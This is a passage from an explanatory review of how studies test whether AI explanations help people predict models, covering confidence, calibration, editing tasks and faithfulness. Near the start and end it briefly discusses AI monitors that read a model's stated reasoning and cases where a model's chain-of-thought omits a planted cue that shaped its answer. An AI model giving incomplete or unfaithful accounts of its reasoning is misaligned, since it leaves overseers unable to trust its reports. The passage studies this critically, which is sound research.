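Language models avoid several problems of human studies. A model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, so earlier explanations and practice can't affect its answers. Researchers can test thousands of items instead of a few dozen, and add placebo and label-leakage conditions at little cost. They can therefore use language models to prepare a human study, for example by finding items that are too easy or explanations that give away the output. Language models could also provide a first estimate of how much an explanation's effect varies between items, though the variation may be different for people.

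Sometimes the intended reader of an explanation is a language model. Mayne and colleagues are partly interested in safety methods that monitor a model's stated reasoning. If another AI system does the monitoring, using that system as the predictor tests the actual user, and it doesn't need to predict as people would.

Before using a language model in place of people, researchers would have to show that it predicts the results of human studies. People and the model would need to see the same items under the same rules, including whether they may decline to answer. Researchers should compare how much explanations improve each one's predictions, because a model can match people's overall accuracy and still respond quite differently to explanations. They should also test many explanations, including some that mislead people. With only three conditions, a model that ranked them at random would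 match the human order one time in six.

This kind of validation is expensive because it needs a large human study. With the variances assumed earlier, showing that an effect lies within 5 points of zero took 163 people per group and 60 items. Showing that a model's gain is within 5 points of people's would take a human study of at least roughly that size for each explanation. Validation would save money only if the result held for later studies, so researchers should record the substitute's predictions for a new human study before running it. A substitute that matches students might not match clinicians, or even students on a different kind of task.

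Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to explain themselves better by using normalised gain as a training goal. If language models do the scoring, training might produce explanations that help other language models but not people. Researchers would then need to test people again, even if the scoring models had matched people before the training.

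## How people's confidence compares with their accuracy

If people could tell how well they understood a model, researchers could ask them instead of running prediction tests. Confidence also matters outside a study, where nobody scores people's predictions. Someone who expects the wrong output may check what the model does if they feel unsure, but probably won't if they feel certain. An explanation can therefore do harm if it raises people's confidence more than their accuracy.

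### Liking, understanding and confidence

People can like an explanation, feel that they understand the model, or be confident in a particular prediction. Ratings of these can differ, though studies often treat them as interchangeable. Someone may find a chart of feature weights clear, believe they roughly understand a loan model, and still be unsure what it will do with the next application.

Only confidence in a prediction can be compared directly with accuracy, because the prediction turns out to be right or wrong. Researchers can also compare people's feeling of understanding with their test scores, but the feeling doesn't imply any particular score. They can check whether people predict better with the explanations they like, although liking an explanation isn't a claim about the model.

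Few studies collect the data needed to compare people's confidence with their accuracy. Rong and colleagues' review of 97 user studies lists 22 that measured how well people felt they understood and 25 that tested their understanding, but only nine are on both lists.

### Measuring overconfidence

In a yes-or-no task, researchers can ask people to state the probability that each prediction is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Then:

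overconfidence = mean stated probability − accuracy

A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right, so that about 70% of the predictions they make with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score judges each stated probability against the result, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

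Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an invented example with 20 predictions:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Right | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 |
| All | 20 | 13 | 4.90 |

This person's mean stated probability is 75% and their accuracy is 65%, so they are overconfident by 10 percentage points. All of the overconfidence comes from the predictions they made at 90%. Their Brier score is 4.90/20, or 0.245, hardly better than they would have got by saying 50% every time. If they had said 70% instead of 90%, the score would have been 0.225.

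Average overconfidence can hide errors that cancel out. Someone who says 90% on half the items and 50% on the rest, and is right on 70% of each, has an average overconfidence of zero, although every probability they stated was 20 points off. Even a perfectly calibrated person can be unable to tell which predictions to check, for example if they are right 65% of the time and always say 65%.

Calibration also takes a lot of data to measure. Someone who is right 90% of the time when they are 90% confident will still get seven or fewer correct in about 7% of sets of ten such predictions.

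### What a rating from 1 to 5 can show

Hong and Roth asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before each prediction. The mean rating rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while accuracy rose by only 2 points.

We can't tell from these numbers whether people were overconfident, because we don't know what probability a rating of 4 stands for. The lowest rating fairly clearly means 50%, since the instructions told people to choose it when they could not predict the answer at all. The highest rating, "extremely confident", could mean many different probabilities. The table uses three possible values for it and assumes equal steps between ratings.

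| If a rating of 5 means | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% sure | 78% | 92% | 15 points |
| 70% sure | 61% | 67% | 6 points |
| 57% sure | 54% | 56% | 2 points |
| Actual accuracy | 61% | 63% | 2 points |

On the first reading, people were already overconfident by 16 points, and explanations increased this to 29. On the second, they were almost perfectly calibrated before the explanations and slightly overconfident afterwards. On the third, they were underconfident throughout.

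The ratings are better evidence that confidence rose more than accuracy. For the two to have risen equally, "extremely confident" would have to mean about 57% sure, which is hard to believe. But the gain in accuracy is uncertain. If the true gain were 7 points, the top of the rough interval calculated earlier, "extremely confident" would have to mean 74% sure. That is still a strange use of the words, but people use rating scales loosely.

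The wording of the question may have contributed to the rise. People rated how confident they were that they could "reason about" the robot's answer. An explanation gives people more to reason about, so they could honestly give a higher rating while remaining unsure of their prediction. Everyone saw the questions first without explanations and then with them, so familiarity may also have raised their confidence.

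Higher confidence can also be justified when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a person predicts a model's answers correctly 80% of the time but is only 60% sure of each prediction. If explanations confirm what they already thought and raise their confidence to 80%, they become well calibrated without changing any predictions. A study that measured only simulation gain would find none and miss this benefit.

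Something like this may have happened with three of Hong and Roth's seven types of follow-up question (added context, word substitutions and changed quantifiers), where people with explanations were right 82% of the time. But it can't account for the whole rise, because they were also fairly confident on the other four types, where they were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The overall mean rating was 4.38. If every answer counted equally, ratings on those four types must have averaged at least 3.9, even if everyone had chosen 5 for every question of the three easier types.

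One participant's written comment shows misplaced confidence. The participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a plausible detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one. They did not report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, which makes it harder to tell how often this happened.

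### Whether people predict better with explanations they rate highly

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The students were rating the explanations, not their own predictions.

The highest-rated explanations were not always the most helpful. On the income data, LIME had the highest mean rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy (11.25 points). But Composite, which combined several methods, had the second-highest rating (5.10) and the smallest gain (0.33 points). On film reviews, students again rated LIME highest, at 4.78, but its gain was smaller than those of three other methods. The margins of error on all these gains are wide, so the rankings could easily differ in another sample.

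Hase and Bansal also compared individual ratings with individual predictions in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points (95% interval, 640 responses). On the income data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3 points (515 responses).

The paper's abstract reports no finding that ratings predict how helpful explanations are, and the text rightly adds that this doesn't prove there is no association. The upper ends of the intervals are large, so the data are compatible with ratings being useless or quite informative. If each extra rating point went with 5 points of accuracy, students would be about 15 points more accurate with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 3.

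The analysis also relates ratings to whether the final prediction was right, not to whether the explanation improved it. If a student rated an explanation highly but would have made the right prediction without it, the analysis still counts the explanation as helpful.

Students may also have rated explanations more highly when the model was right, although the researchers told them to ignore whether it was. On the income data, the mean rating was 5.09 when the model was right and 4.64 when it was wrong, each with a margin of ±0.27. Hase and Bansal report that the difference was not significant. But treating the two means as independent gives a difference of 0.45 with a margin of about ±0.38, which would be significant.

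### The illusion of explanatory depth

People misjudge their understanding of things much simpler than AI models. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* explains their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as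 cooking pasta.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of AI models produce the same illusion in people without technical training. They suspected that explanations of single predictions would, because readers might generalize from a few cases to a rule that doesn't hold elsewhere, or mistake knowing which features a model uses for knowing how it combines them.

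In one study, participants felt they understood a model less well after researchers examined their understanding of it. They played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The display shaded up to seven facts about each borrower according to their SHAP values, which show how far each fact pushed the estimate up or down. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so a fact could matter a great deal for one borrower and hardly at all for another. The researchers observed 40 people in moderated sessions, then tested their hypotheses on 107 crowd workers without a moderator.

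This suggests that a rating taken right after people read an explanation is unreliable, but a lower rating after a test doesn't prove that the first was too high. Any difficult test might make people more modest. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that people also lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining an unrelated phenomenon. If so, finding particular gaps in their knowledge isn't the only reason people lower their ratings. They may have realised that they overestimate themselves in general, or the task may have discouraged them.

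People may also interpret the rating question differently the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" Someone who first rates how well they can use a loan model's estimates, and later rates how well they know how the model produces them, hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the scale, which should have reduced this problem.

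Regression to the mean is a less serious objection. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, it explains part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. But regression would not lower a whole group's average rating unless researchers had picked its members for their high ratings.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, which suggests that tests don't just make people modest about everything. But explaining a mechanism is also harder than naming a capital city, so the difficulty of the test could account for some of the difference.

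Two extra groups would help to separate these possibilities. One would see the AI explanations and then take an equally hard test on another subject, which would show how much ratings fall for reasons unrelated to the model. The other would see the model's outputs without explanations and then take the original test. If its ratings fell just as much, the explanations would not have created the illusion. Researchers should also compare the ratings with test scores, because a fall from 6 to 4 doesn't show which rating was more accurate.

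### Higher ratings for systems that cannot see colour

Explanations can also improve people's opinion of the system itself. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations would help people notice a simple defect in systems that answer questions about images. The researchers gave the systems some images in colour and others in greyscale, while participants saw all of them in colour. They used only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour image and wrongly with the greyscale one, so they could trace each wrong answer to the missing colour.

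One group of 80 people saw only the systems' answers, and another 80 also saw the system's written explanation for each answer. Each person judged 32 items, some with colour inputs and some with greyscale. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the system's overall competence and its ability to recognise colours, shapes, materials and the general scene. The table shows the ratings for greyscale inputs, averaged over the four combinations of system and dataset.

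| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to lower the colour rating, or at least not raise it, but it rose along with all the others. This may be because the explanations often named colours that the system could not see. One system wrongly said that a photograph showed autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It presumably guessed that the trees were green because trees usually are.

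"Illusion of competence" fairly describes the rise in the colour ratings, but it is a strong term for their level, since a mean of 2.20 is still on the "disagree" side of the scale. Both groups also rated colour recognition lower than the other three abilities. Some of the other increases may have been corrections. A system without colour can still recognise shapes, so people who saw only its wrong answers may have judged it too harshly. The researchers had predicted that explanations would raise ratings of overall competence.

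Participants also had little chance to spot a pattern, since they saw a mixture of systems, some with colour and some without. People who used one colour-blind system for weeks might notice the problem. Participants didn't have to predict any answers, and a person's opinion of a system, whether high or low, may not show how well they can predict its mistakes.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

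People can also become overconfident by drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, even when the explanation is accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, classified people as having a high or low risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that the explanations were correct.

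Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- Feature importance is a chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A decision surface is a map of how one person's result would change if two of their measurements changed.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter a person's result.
- Model architecture is the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation.

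For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements true or false. For example, a feature-importance chart can show that the model relies heavily on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk.

| | Statements the explanation settles | Statements it does not settle |
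|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% on average | 39% or less for every kind of explanation |
| Mean confidence | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | about 8 points | about 28 points or more |

The last row treats the ratings as probabilities. That is more reasonable for a 0 to 100 scale than for a 1 to 5 scale, but the researchers asked people how confident they were, not how likely they were to be right.

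When the explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, people who judged the statement correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When the explanation didn't show this, the pattern reversed. With feature importance and model architecture, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

People's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand were a better guide to how accurately they read it than to whether they noticed its limits. They rated feature importance and decision surfaces as easier than counterfactuals and model architecture. They also judged statements that the explanation settled more accurately with feature importance (68%) and decision surfaces (85%) than with counterfactuals (53%) or model architecture (50%). But they recognised statements that the explanation left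 unsettled most often with counterfactuals.

Test questions usually have a definite answer, so some participants may have been reluctant to say they couldn't tell. They may also have used what they knew about health. Someone who says that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes is probably right about the model, even though the chart doesn't show it. In a prediction study, that answer would be marked correct. The experiment shows that people misjudge which conclusions an explanation supports, but not that their beliefs about the model are wrong as often.

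Three of the same researchers later tried to correct such misreadings in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. All nine used the curves to judge which features had mattered most to the applicant's current score, which the curves can't show.

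Supplying the missing information often didn't help. Some participants kept their misreading even when they had three different explanations side by side, or when a chatbot answered their question with a more suitable explanation. People in the interviews tended to take the extra explanations as support for what they already believed, or to ignore them. This is a problem for the proposal in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) to pair explanations so that each supplies what the other leaves out.

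The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation on the screen can't answer their question and then provides one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, some of whom saw feature weights for individual applicants while others saw ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group had only a short note about what it shows, another had a chatbot that described its limits, and a third had the full chatbot.

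After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The third row of the table is recalculated from the first two.

| | Note only | Chatbot describing limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
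| Feature weights, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature weights, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature weights, unanswerable questions | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

With feature weights, accuracy on the answerable questions rose by about 12 points, so the chatbots don't seem to have simply taught people to choose "cannot tell". Choosing it every time would score 60% overall, but the habit would have lowered accuracy on the answerable questions. Extra study time more plausibly explains part of the advantage over the note. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each practice applicant, and took about 16 minutes in all, compared with 10 for the others. Time can't explain why the full chatbot did better than the one that only described limits, since those two groups took almost equally long.

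People who learn that an explanation can't settle a question should become less sure of any answer they drew from it. The researchers asked participants how clear, detailed and helpful they found the material, but not how confident they were in their answers, so it is unknown whether the chatbot reduced overconfidence as well as mistakes.

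## Whether predicting outputs shows understanding

Because people's own sense of understanding is a poor guide, researchers often use simulation accuracy as a check on it. The reasoning, which papers seldom spell out, has three steps:

1. A person who understands a model can predict its outputs.
2. An explanation that conveys understanding will therefore make people's predictions more accurate.
3. The gain in accuracy therefore measures how much understanding the explanation conveyed.

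A gain in accuracy shows greater understanding only if nothing else could have improved people's predictions. The absence of a gain shows a lack of understanding only if understanding always improves the predictions people make during a study. Both assumptions fail in some cases. Similarly, flu usually causes a fever, but a doctor can't diagnose flu from a temperature alone, because fever has other causes and some people with flu don't have one.

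### What it means to understand a model

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, found no agreed account of understanding that suits AI explanations. It distinguishes knowing why a model gave a particular output, understanding the model as a whole, and knowing only which outputs go with which inputs. Simulation accuracy most directly measures the third. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) explicitly chooses to measure "functional understanding" because deep structural knowledge is harder to measure.

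Freeborn (2026) sets a higher standard in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. To understand a property of a system, a person or machine must have an internal model that tracks real regularities in the system and be able to derive predictions from it rather than recall memorised ones. Freeborn uses this definition to discuss whether neural networks understand the world, but it also fits a person trying to understand a neural network.

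On this account, a regularity differs from a memorised list because it is shorter:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(D) is the length of a full list of the observed outputs, L(H) is the length of a proposed rule, and L(D | H) is the length of what someone who knows the rule would still have to list, such as its exceptions. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 film reviews "positive" or "negative". Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits, one per review. If a rule takes 100 bits to state and is right about all but 50 reviews, identifying the exceptions takes about 280 more, for a total of about 380. Someone who knows the rule has grasped something about the classifier, unlike someone who has memorized the 1,000 labels.

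Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from his three laws, but had to accept elliptical orbits as a basic fact. Newton derived these orbits from an inverse-square law of attraction. Both would get nearly full marks on a test of planetary positions, and the difference between them would appear only on other questions, such as how fast a stone falls.

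### Hard cases for the argument

Someone who has memorised a classifier's outputs for 50 reviews and knows nothing else about it will score 100% on those reviews and about 50% on any others, so a test on new inputs will reveal the memorisation. But people can also predict outputs for new inputs without understanding the model. They can give each new review the same output as the most similar one they remember, or use a rule that happens to agree with the model on the test inputs.

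The apartment-price study shows how a wrong rule can give correct predictions. In its main comparison, the two-feature and eight-feature formulas gave the same rounded prices, so someone who knew only the first could have predicted the second's prices perfectly without realising that it used six other features. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that scientists train on natural phenomena. Even if a model reproduces every output of a phenomenon and an explanation describes the model correctly, the phenomenon itself may work differently.

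A person can also know something true about a model that a prediction test will rarely detect. If a loan model has 200 rules, each of which decides 0.5% of applications, a person who knows one rule and guesses on the other applications will be right 50.25% of the time. In a test with 60 applications, there is a 74% chance that the rule won't apply to any. Yet if the rule is that the model refuses everyone over 70, the person has learned something important. This person would get full marks on Chen and colleagues' precision score, but so would someone who knew all 200 rules.

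People can know exactly how a system works and still be unable to predict it, because they can't work out what follows from what they know. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Physicists know the equations that govern the motion but can't predict it by solving them. The people who saw all eight coefficients of the apartment model had a milder version of this problem.

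People may also understand an explanation while reading it and forget it before the test, as some of Hase and Bansal's students reported. If they forget half of what they learned, the study may measure only about half of the gain. Whether this should count against the explanation depends on its purpose. A doctor who sees a new explanation with every patient doesn't need to remember the last one, but someone who reads about a model once to learn what to expect from it needs to remember what they read.

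### Predicting and editing hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues designed their study of hotel reviews to address the last two problems. To reduce forgetting, they gave crowd workers one test review after every two training reviews, instead of testing them only at the end. To give credit for partial knowledge, they asked workers to change the model's output as well as predict it.

People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, while the linear model was right on 87.8% of reviews and BERT on 89.8%. The researchers chose this task partly because people have few preconceptions about it, which makes them less likely to give their own answer when asked to predict the model's.

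The 173 workers were in seven groups of about 25. Over roughly 90 minutes, each worker read 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then saw it along with the model's confidence. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its output, both of which updated as they typed. They could change incidental details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not what the review said about the stay. Workers averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to about 225 edited texts. They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each output they changed.

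Workers in the groups with explanations saw highlighted words in the training reviews after they had guessed, but saw no explanations with the test reviews. For the linear model, the highlighting showed the weight of each word. For BERT, it came from LIME, from Integrated Gradients, or from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The student gave the same output as BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One more group saw the student's highlighting and a list of its 20 strongest words for each class.

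The editing results in the table are for test reviews only.

| Model and explanation | Outputs predicted correctly | Outputs changed by editing | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear model, its word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
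| BERT, student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, student's word weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

As noted earlier, no explanation clearly improved prediction, even for the linear model, whose output depends only on a weighted sum over words. But workers saw weights only for the words in 20 reviews, so they had no weights for many of the words in a new review.

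Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their workers could try out the model on texts of their own. But the estimates are still imprecise. The largest estimated gain, from the student's word weights, was 3.4 points with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 8.8, so the study could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points. The accuracy figures also combine all 30 guesses, including the first, which workers made before seeing any explanation. If workers learned steadily through the session, their average gain would be only about half their gain by the end.

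The differences between explanations were much clearer in the editing task. The group with the word lists lowered BERT's confidence by an estimated 14.3 points more than the control group did (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The student's highlighting without the lists had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Integrated Gradients helped only while the highlighting was visible, and LIME didn't help. Workers did pay attention to LIME: 67% of the time, the first word they replaced was among the fifth of words that LIME highlighted most strongly, a higher share than for any other method. But changing those words affected BERT less than changing the words highlighted by the student or Integrated Gradients.

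Arora and colleagues call the extra 3-point fall in confidence for the linear model statistically significant, but the interval in their table, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero. Their regression accounted for differences between sets of reviews but not between individual workers, so the intervals may all be too narrow. The effect of the word lists is large enough that it would probably remain significant after correcting for this.

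### Whether editing is a better test

Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks for future studies. They argue that people may learn a few of the associations a model relies on without knowing how these combine to produce an output. A worker has to weigh up the whole review to predict BERT's output, but may be able to change that output with a few influential words, because the worker decides where to put them. Similarly, the person who knows one loan rule out of 200 gains almost nothing from it in a prediction test, but could get any application refused by changing the applicant's age to 71.

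Editing also tests whether people know what causes the output. A worker might predict fairly well from words that tend to appear alongside the ones the model uses, but changing those words would have little effect on the output.

However, the workers who were best at changing BERT's output were no better than the control group at predicting it. The word lists may have worked like a leaked label in a prediction test, since a worker could insert a listed word without knowing anything else about BERT. About 18% of the insertions in test reviews contained words from the lists, so workers remembered at least some of them after the lists were removed from the screen. All workers, including the control group, could also see the model's confidence during the test and keep trying words until something worked. Trial and error alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the lists gave the workers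 who had seen them better words to try.

Editing and prediction therefore seem to measure different kinds of knowledge. Someone trying to stop fraudsters from getting past a fake-review filter needs to know which changes to a review will fool it, while a hotel owner wondering which reviews it will remove needs to predict its ordinary behaviour.

### Predicting a model and making decisions with it

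Many explanations are meant to help people make their own decisions, and predicting the model is only a stand-in for that. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation when people predicted an AI's outputs and when they made their own decisions. The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that classified each meal by whether its share of fat was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and its explanations could reveal why. In one case, the similar meals suggested that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

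In the prediction task, 183 crowd workers saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 65 workers saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and judged the fat content themselves. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: accuracy where the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% |
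| Prediction task: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: accuracy where the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy where the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People predicted the AI's outputs equally well with either explanation. But in the decision task, people overruled the AI's mistakes much more often when they saw similar meals, even though most of them preferred the ingredient list. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

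Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task takes more effort, because people can't predict the AI without studying the explanation, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay closer attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. This fits the suggestion, but the group was small and mostly graduate students.

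The results of the two tasks differed more in which explanation people preferred than in how accurate people were. Overall accuracy in the decision task didn't differ significantly between the explanations either, and showing similar meals helped more only when the AI was wrong. The prediction task was also a weak test. Workers knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, 11 points more than the average worker. No group made predictions without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations misled people or many workers weren't trying.

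A better prediction task might have given the same result as the decision task. The study compared only two explanations, so it shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but not how often this happens. The apartment study found a sharper conflict. Showing people a simple model's coefficients helped them predict its prices but made its worst errors harder for them to correct.

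### Matching explanations to tasks

An explanation may also suit one kind of prediction better than another. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested this with explanations that gave each feature a weight. They wrote the task models themselves, as mathematical functions, so they could construct explanations with chosen properties:

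- Faithful weights reproduce the model's outputs as closely as possible on inputs near the one explained.
- Robust weights stay almost the same from one input to a similar one.
- Sparse weights are mostly zero, so there is less to read.

A fourth kind of explanation was both sparse and robust. People used the explanations to predict the model's output (forward simulation), to say whether changing one feature would raise or lower the output, or to detect whether the model had used a forbidden feature.

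The researchers first ran the experiment with small decision trees as simulated users and found 17 differences between explanations to test for in people. They then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 per condition. Participants saw ten worked examples about the health of imaginary aliens, then answered 30 questions, each with an explanation.

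Seven of the 17 differences were significant in the human participants, and none was reversed. Faithful explanations were clearly best for detecting the forbidden feature, and weaker evidence suggested that they helped with forward simulation. Robust explanations did best on questions about changing a feature, though only their advantage over sparse explanations was significant.

Nofshin and colleagues also report that 13 of the 17 differences held among the top-scoring half of each condition. This is less convincing because it selects people by the same score that the study compares. Suppose one explanation lets half of its readers answer all 30 questions correctly, another lets a tenth do so, and everyone else guesses and gets 15 right. The average scores differ by 6 questions, but the top-half averages differ by 12.

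Robust explanations succeeded even though they described the model less accurately around each input. The model in that task followed a steady trend with small ripples on top, as does the simpler function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x). Near x = 0.157 this function has a slope of −1, so an accurate local explanation would be that raising x lowers the output. But raising x by 1 raises the output by about 0.9. A less exact explanation that described only the upward trend would correctly predict this increase.

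Some participants with robust explanations did well without using them, by working out from the examples which measurements raised or lowered an alien's risk score. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that these explanations were easier to ignore because they never changed, so people could concentrate on the measurements. If so, the explanations raised accuracy partly for reasons unrelated to their content, which contradicts the last step of the argument from prediction to understanding. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from participants' written accounts of their strategies and the study had no group without explanations.

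The forbidden-feature task shows another limit of prediction tests. If the forbidden feature has a weight of 0.05, people can ignore it and still predict nearly every output. An auditor who relied on their high accuracy would miss that the model uses the forbidden feature.

### Whether better prediction is evidence of faithfulness

Some researchers also conclude from a gain in accuracy that the explanation correctly describes what determined the model's output. According to *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, the leakage-adjusted score described earlier assumes this. Mayne and colleagues draw the same conclusion when language models' written explanations improve accuracy, and point out that LIME already fits its explanations to predict the model's outputs on nearby inputs.

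A gain in prediction accuracy is evidence that an explanation is faithful only to the extent that unfaithful explanations are less likely to produce one. Mayne and colleagues accept that a gain alone doesn't confirm that an explanation gives the model's true criteria. Explanations taken from other models produced most of the gain, so the gain is weak evidence that a model has reported its own criteria.

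The choice of test inputs also matters. Suppose a loan model bases its decisions on postcode but its explanations cite income, and the two criteria give the same answer for 900 out of 1,000 applicants. Someone who believes the explanations will predict the model's decisions with 90% accuracy across all 1,000 applicants. If researchers test only the 100 applicants for whom the criteria disagree, the same person will get every prediction wrong.

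*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how a model's written reasoning can contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce its answer, yet omit a cue that researchers planted in the prompt to influence that answer. The paper suggests that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list every influence. This is reasonable for minor influences, but the omission is serious if the model would have answered differently without the cue. A prediction test will reveal the omission only if the test includes the same question with the cue removed.

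*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, is more sceptical about language models' explanations of their own answers. It calls them highly plausible and potentially useful for action, but "questionably faithful". It argues that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models can write coherent justifications for wrong answers.

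The paper deliberately leaves simulatability aside, but some of its objections to other tests of faithfulness also apply to prediction. Many of those tests alter an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The paper objects that a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep the same answer after researchers have removed all the relevant words. If a trivial change in wording alters the answer, an observer will mispredict the model even when the explanation was accurate, and the test will understate the explanation's faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using real records in a standard format. They also found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over explanations from other models, which is some evidence against the claim that models have no access to their own decision process.

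*From Plausible to Actionable* also claims that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. People successfully used Arora and colleagues' word lists to change BERT's output, even though the lists came from a model that only imitates BERT. This seems to contradict the claim, but the imitation disagreed with BERT on about 12% of reviews, and the lists didn't show which ones. Such an explanation can be useful to someone who can try again when it fails, but it is much riskier for someone who has to rely on it in a single case.

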